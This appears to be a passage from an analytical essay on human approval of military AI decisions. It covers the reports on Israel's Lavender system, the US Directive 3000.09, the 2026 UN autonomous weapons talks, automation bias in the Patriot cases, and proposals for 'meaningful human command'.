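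Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the Lavender system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, which would not have caught a male civilian marked by mistake.

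The Israeli military denied this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues also call the reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation, though they don't set out the evidence. In their view, the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made much of the decision when they set that level, before any analyst saw a name.

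Even if Abraham's account is accurate, the short checks don't show that the officers had too much work. Fifty 20-second checks take less than 17 minutes. The army could have given each case more time without hiring anyone, so the limit would have come from orders or pressure to produce targets quickly. Reducing operators' workload therefore doesn't ensure that they will use the time saved to think.

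Decision aids can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System and 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 were support staff who approved nothing, but some would have handled the information and could have questioned it.

### What US policy requires

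Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), doesn't define an appropriate level or specify who decides what it is.

Some other requirements are more specific. Operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status, and know which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. The Pentagon must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

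The directive's policy section doesn't mention workload. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of robots or requests per operator. A realistic test could reveal that operators have too much to do, but only if the testers give them as many robots and other duties as they would have in combat.

The directive also generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person chooses. According to Just Security, the semi-autonomous category roughly matches weapons with a human in the loop. An army could therefore avoid the senior review by adding an approval button, even if operators then approve every request without looking. The directive doesn't cover unarmed robots, such as the supply vehicle at the bridge.

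The directive may soon change. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating it passed on 3 September 2026, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited the use of human judgement.

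A Senate committee has backed a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the phrase harder for a later administration to drop, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would look like.

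The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That assurance is hard to assess without knowing which decisions count as critical.

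It is also unclear whether anyone will collect the records needed to check how operators decide. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without that monitoring, commanders can't see whether operators refuse bad requests more often than good ones.

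### The UN talks at the end of 2026

International law already applies to these weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, an expert group agreed on possible elements of new rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding.

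The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

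More than 100 states wanted a treaty. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed the talks and the United States didn't support binding rules. Since the convention works by consensus, a few objections were enough to prevent a stronger mandate.

Kahn and colleagues report that a May 2025 draft from the expert group called on states to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible. A state could do this partly by limiting how many requests each operator handles, but the provision doesn't mention workload. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, also calls for training to reduce automation bias. Training would have helped the Patriot crew recognise a false alarm, but an operator with 120 requests an hour would still have at most 30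 seconds for each.

### Does approval of each action protect anyone?

People who favour approving each action argue that a person can notice what the machine has missed and refuse. The experiments partly support this. In Mercado's study, operators rejected more bad plans when the software explained its reasons, and most West Point cadets resisted wrong advice. But in the experiment with pedestrians, operators who had to approve every suggestion changed too many good ones, so approval can also add mistakes.

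Requiring approval also limits the pace of attacks, even if the operator is careless. An attack can't go ahead while the operator is asleep, out of contact or busy, and there can't be more attacks than approvals. The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had taken longer to answer, though the same delay would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

### Who takes the blame?

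In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who supposedly supervises a machine may end up taking the blame for it. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. But the operator, who had little control over what happened, protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

A civilian case fits her argument well. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

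The Patriot cases fit Elish's account less well. The British inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules, and listed faults in the software, training and equipment. But the general first asked about the operators' vigilance, and it took Hawley's team to trace the problem back to the Army's own choices. Elish describes a real danger, but a thorough investigation can avoid it.

Her objection doesn't show that approval is useless. An operator who had ample time and clear evidence, and still approved an attack on an ambulance, would deserve much of the blame. If a commander had instead given the operator 120 requests an hour, the commander should share the blame. An investigator would therefore need to know how many robots the operator was supervising, how long each request stayed open, and what the display showed, as well as who approved the attack.

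### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing human responsibility mainly with the commander. It argues that "meaningful human control", a popular standard in debates about autonomous weapons, is based on the assumption that machines can do little alone and that people must manage them closely. The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

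Their alternative builds on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and decides how much risk is acceptable, then leaves subordinates to work out the details. With robots, the commander would exercise judgement mainly through these earlier choices, and would still monitor the mission but wouldn't have to direct every action.

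This describes the Patriot shootings better than an account of the crew's last minute does. People had already chosen the classification criteria, the training and the automatic mode, and had sent the battery into action without all its communications equipment. The approach also fits the evidence from Fort Campbell, where launching a prepared plan added little to the commanders' workload.

But the Patriot case also shows that people can make bad choices in advance, when they have plenty of time. Moving the decision to the commander removes the pressure of the last few seconds, but also a chance to catch the commander's mistakes. As with any advance authorisation, the commander won't know exactly what the machine will find.

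Robots also differ from the human subordinates for whom armies developed mission command. A soldier who finds a school bus beside a target can recognise that the commander wouldn't want the attack, even if the orders didn't mention one. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Until a robot can reliably recognise when its orders no longer fit the situation, its commander would still need to set points where it must stop and ask, and give someone enough time to answer.
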